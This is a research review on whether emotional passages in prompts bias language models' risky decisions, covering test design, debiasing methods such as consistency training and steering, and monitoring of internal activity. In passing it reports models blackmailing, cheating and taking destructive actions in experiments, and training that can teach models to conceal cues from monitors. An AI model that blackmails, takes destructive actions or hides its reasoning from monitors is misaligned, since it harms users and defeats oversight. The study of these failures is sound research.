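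If few tasks contain an irrelevant emotion, training would do little to separate the two rules. For example, if 2% of tasks contain one, and the human-like rule makes the worse choice 12 percentage points more often on those tasks, it would make the worse choice only 0.24 points more often overall.

There is better evidence that calm tests can miss the difference. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* scored how strongly models encouraged people with risky plans, from 0 to 100. When the person expressed no emotion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seemed about equally cautious, scoring 8.0 and 10.1. When the person was distressed, GPT-5.5's score rose to 21.2, while Claude Opus 4.8's did not change significantly (6.9).

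The claim that pretraining favors the human-like rule is mostly an inference. Anthropic argues that developers can't specify how an assistant should behave in every situation, so a model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people. Base models contain emotion vectors. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found a related pattern for irrelevant hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Across six model families, the mechanism through which a hint affects the answer already existed after pretraining, and post-training adjusted it. But Berg and Kaiser found that pleasantness barely influenced a base model's choices, so a representation learned in pretraining may not affect decisions until later.

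Emotional contexts change some decisions, as the shopping and endorsement experiments show, but not all. Ho and colleagues found no reliable average effect in a card game, and Zhao and colleagues found very little effect on math and medical questions.

### Role-play, good judgment and ordinary flaws

A model that refuses a gamble after being told to act afraid is doing what the user asked. A first-person story can have a similar effect without any instruction, because the model may continue as the narrator. Researchers can check for this by stating in the prompt that the story belongs to an unrelated task and that the choice is for someone else. If the effect disappears, the model was probably role-playing.

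Developers may also want a model to respond to emotion. In the endorsement experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 treated signs of emotional vulnerability as a reason for more caution, which is a defensible response to someone who is about to quit a job while burned out. Developers should write down the response they want before they run the test, so that they don't excuse every result afterward as intended.

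A third objection is that a bias already visible in training is an ordinary flaw. In a possible example, Reichman and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions about passages from old books, sorted by emotional tone. The model answered 48% of questions correctly for neutral passages and 31% for angry ones. After training on the same dataset, it answered 58% and 42% correctly. If tone causes that gap, the developers could have seen it during training. However, the neutral passages averaged 177 words and the others only 44 to 77, so tone may not be the cause.

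These questions separate the cases:

| Question | Answer expected for misgeneralization | What the other answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect survive a statement that the passage is unrelated? | Yes | Role-play |
| Would the developers endorse the response? | No | Intended behavior |
| Does the model choose well on calm versions of the task? | Yes | A general weakness |
| Did emotional cases in training already show the bias? | No | An ordinary flaw |
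| Does the model still respond to payoffs after the emotional passage? | Yes | Confusion |

By these criteria, Qwen3-8B's muddled reply under a strong injection of fear looks like confusion.

The warmth-trained models of Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to misgeneralization, since training meant to change only their tone also made them less accurate with sad users. The shopping agents might qualify too, but nobody has ruled out that they mistook the narrator for the customer. Outsiders also can't check whether a commercial model's bias was visible in training.

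### A sound test, with a worked example

A test should use new problems, since a model may know the published answers to famous ones. It should also compare a frightening passage with a dull one of the same length. Suppose a model chooses the risky option at these rates (the numbers are invented):

| Text before the choice | Risky choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Dull passage | 57% |
| Frightening passage | 45% |

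The total drop is 15 points, from 60 to 45. Adding any text would account for 3 of those points, since the score with the dull passage is 57. That leaves 12 points attributable to the frightening content. Without the dull passage, a researcher would attribute all 15 points to that content and overstate its effect by a quarter.

The 12 points could still come from the topic instead of the fear. If a dry report of the same frightening event produced 54% risky choices, the topic would account for 3 of the 12 points and the emotional telling for the other 9.

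With 100 runs per passage, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference extends from about −2 to 26, so the result could be due to chance. An experiment would need about 270 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Those runs should cover many passages and gambles, because 270 runs with one story about a house fire would measure only the effect of that story.

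Researchers should also vary the emotion's intensity, since moderate and strong anger had different effects in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. And they should check that the passages convey the intended emotion. Ho and colleagues had six models rate the emotions in their own scenes and dropped two, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 Mini, whose ratings for anger and sadness overlapped.

Technical faults can hide an effect. In the first round of the endorsement experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies were cut off and some of GPT-5.5's were empty, which made both models look unaffected by emotion. Both proved susceptible once the researchers fixed the problem and collected the replies again. Scoring shortcuts can also mislead. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that the answer implied by a model's first output token disagreed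 with its written answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

Finally, the choices need two separate scores. One is how much expected value the emotion costs. Suppose the options are $20 for certain and a gamble worth $22 on average. If fear lowers the rate of risky choices by 12 percentage points, it costs an average of 0.12 × $2 = $0.24 per decision. If the gamble were worth $18, the same drop would save $0.24. The test should include both kinds of gamble, because fear would seem to improve decisions if every gamble were worth less than the certain option.

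The other score measures how closely the model's change matches the change in people given the same passages and gambles. A model could match people perfectly and still make choices that lose its user money. Researchers should report the raw choices as well as fitted quantities such as lambda, because standard theories may not describe the model's choices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory captured the risk preferences of Gemma 2 9B.

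### What could reduce the bias

Most debiasing trials have studied non-emotional biases, such as stereotypes or the influence of a user's hint, so they are only a rough guide to what would reduce biases linked to fear or anger.

| Remedy | Tested on emotional effects? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit decision rules | Not directly | General warnings can backfire |
| Comparing options side by side | No | Needs several similar choices |
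| Reasoning | Yes | Can increase the effect of emotion |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, on expressed distress | May also remove useful responses |
| Steering toward calm | Yes | Can make agents act too quickly |
| Monitoring internal activity | Partly | May miss unemotional misbehavior |
| Curating pretraining text | No | Expensive and slow to test |

**Rules and prompts.** In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models instructions meant to counteract bias. The instructions greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option listed and raised accuracy on questions that invite stereotypes by 5.9%. But they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment tasks, which include anchoring and sunk costs. A precise rule may work better than a general warning. In Payne's experiment, telling models to calculate expected values removed the framing effect, though this rule works only when payoffs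 and probabilities are known.

Another approach is to separate the judgment from the personal response. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had twelve models analyze 3,575 company filings for different kinds of investors. The investor's outlook influenced how the models read the evidence. Asking for one output based on the evidence and another tailored to the investor reduced this influence but did not remove it, and the benefit varied greatly between models. An assistant could similarly assess an investment first and respond to the user's distress afterward.

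Models can also reduce bias by revising their own answers. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice. Guided self-revision, alone or after training, ranked best overall among the methods compared, and average bias fell as low as 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. *DeFrame* (2026) had models consider alternative wordings, write guidelines and revise. Guidelines and revision alone reduced bias, but only the full combination reliably reduced the difference between wordings. That difference more closely resembles emotional bias, which also changes answers when the relevant facts stay the same.

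**Comparison and reasoning.** Yechiam and Tarabeih repeated a test of copied loss aversion with GPT-4o, but had it answer all the lotteries together. Reports of loss-averse or gain-seeking people then changed its choices only when the gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not lower its expected payoff. This remedy is easy to apply, though nobody seems to have tried it after a frightening passage. Reasoning alone is less promising, because Tak and colleagues found that it moved choices toward expected value but also made them more sensitive to induced emotion.

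**Consistency training** fine-tunes a model to answer the same way with and without some irrelevant text, and an emotional bias violates almost exactly this condition. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the method to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. Matching the model's answers and matching its internal activity both worked.

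In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, only training Gemma 3 27B to match answers reduced its distress. The model learned to reply calmly even after repeated rejection, and its rate of strong distress fell to nearly zero. Three methods that matched internal activity raised the rate above that of the untrained model.

The main danger is that the model learns to ignore useful information. Gupta and colleagues used four consistency methods to train two small models to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B." Hints toward the right answer lost about as much influence as hints toward the wrong one. Adjusting one method to account for whether the hint was right mostly weakened the training. By analogy, a model trained to ignore panic about car crashes might also ignore panic about a smell of gas, so any trial should test both.

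The results also suggest that training masked the influence of hints without fully removing it. Training used hints placed before the question. When hints were placed at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of their harmful influence. The components that had carried hints to the answer also remained in use, and resetting them corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints.

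*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a newer method meant to avoid teaching concealment. The method matches only how often the model gives the biased answer, and leaves the model free to mention the hint. In two open-weight models, this reduced hint-following about as much as a standard method did, while the models largely continued to mention the hint. A model trained this way on emotional passages could still say that a story was upsetting, which would help people monitor the model.

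Reichman and colleagues tried to separate emotion from meaning more directly. They rewrote passages in different emotional tones and penalized the model when the unemotional part of its internal activity differed between versions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method raised accuracy by about 3 points on average when they trained on neutral questions, but lowered it by 5 to 8 points when they trained and tested on their emotionally balanced dataset.

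Developers could also train models on examples of good choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of examples generated from an economic model of a rational agent. The fine-tuned model's preferences shifted substantially, but one fitted parameter moved away from its target, and the fine-tuned model's actions sometimes contradicted its stated beliefs.

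Huang and colleagues also steered two models by subtracting bias directions from their internal activity, which reduced bias scores by 26% to 32%. Llama's average performance on 25 other tests fell by less than a point, but Qwen's fell by 19 points when they steered against judgment biases. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the model. There is stronger evidence that steering toward calm reduces blackmail and cheating, but relaxed emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions.

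**Monitoring.** Anthropic suggests treating a spike in desperation or panic as a warning that a model may be about to misbehave. Such a monitor would also flag many harmless conversations. If 1% of decisions were distorted, and the monitor flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Peiris warns that the monitor could also miss a model that calmly conceals what it has done, if situations rather than emotions drive the behavior.

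A monitor can also learn the wrong signal. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier that identified biased conditions from a model's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, then found that it was detecting the debiasing instruction in the unbiased prompts. They rewrote the biased and unbiased prompts so that both gave advice about the same mental shortcut, and accuracy averaged 97.8%. But one version still encouraged the shortcut and the other discouraged it, so the classifier may have detected the advice instead of the bias.

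Anthropic also proposes adding examples of composed empathy and resilience under pressure to pretraining data. Tice and colleagues showed that adding text about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the data, could change a model's choices, so the idea is plausible. No published trial seems to have tested this approach on emotional bias.

A developer who needs a remedy now can most reasonably start by having the model make its decision separately from its response to the user's feelings, using an explicit rule where one exists. This takes little effort and still lets the model use emotion when it matters. Consistency training is the best candidate for a lasting fix, provided that its tests include cases where emotions carry relevant information.

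### When researchers want the bias

Some researchers need models that make human mistakes. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a model to give simulated traders loss-averse intentions, while ordinary rules set their prices. A model that always maximized expected value could not produce those intentions.

Base models predict people's choices better than post-trained ones do, and the gap is growing. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning made these predictions slightly worse on average (d = 0.11), but that the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater certainty in the models' answers did not fully explain the effect.

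*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Once a model matches human behavior, training it with any reward that favors some answers over others makes the match worse. However, *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models better at simulating people's answers to questions on which most people agree, and worse on questions where people disagree.

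Asking an assistant to act human reproduces human behavior poorly. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models drifted toward profit-maximizing choices. Human examples in the prompt moved them closer to people but did not reproduce the variety in human choices. Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, education and questionnaire results barely improved predictions of that person's choices. Telling a model to act afraid can have too strong an effect, producing simulated investors who refuse every gamble.

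Training on human data works better. Fine-tuning Centaur on psychology experiments improved its predictions even in tasks it had not seen (d = 0.28). Developers can therefore use different models, or at least different training, for simulating people and for giving advice.

An assistant still needs to understand frightened people, for instance to warn a user that other investors may panic. Developers could test for this by asking a model two questions after the same frightening passage. The model should predict the effect of fear when asked what a frightened investor would do, but when asked what the user should do, it should give the same recommendation as it would after a dull passage.
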